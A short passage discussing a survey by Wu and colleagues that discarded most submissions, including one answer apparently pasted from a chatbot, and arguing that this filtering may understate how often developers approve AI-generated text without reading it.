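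Wu and colleagues discarded 380 of 583 survey submissions, including 251 completed too quickly. One answer in a rejected response began "A strong survey response would be:", apparently pasted from a chatbot. Removing such responses makes the data more reliable but may remove the people most likely to accept AI text without reading it. If so, the remaining sample is more careful than developers in general, and the survey understates how often developers approve things without reading them.
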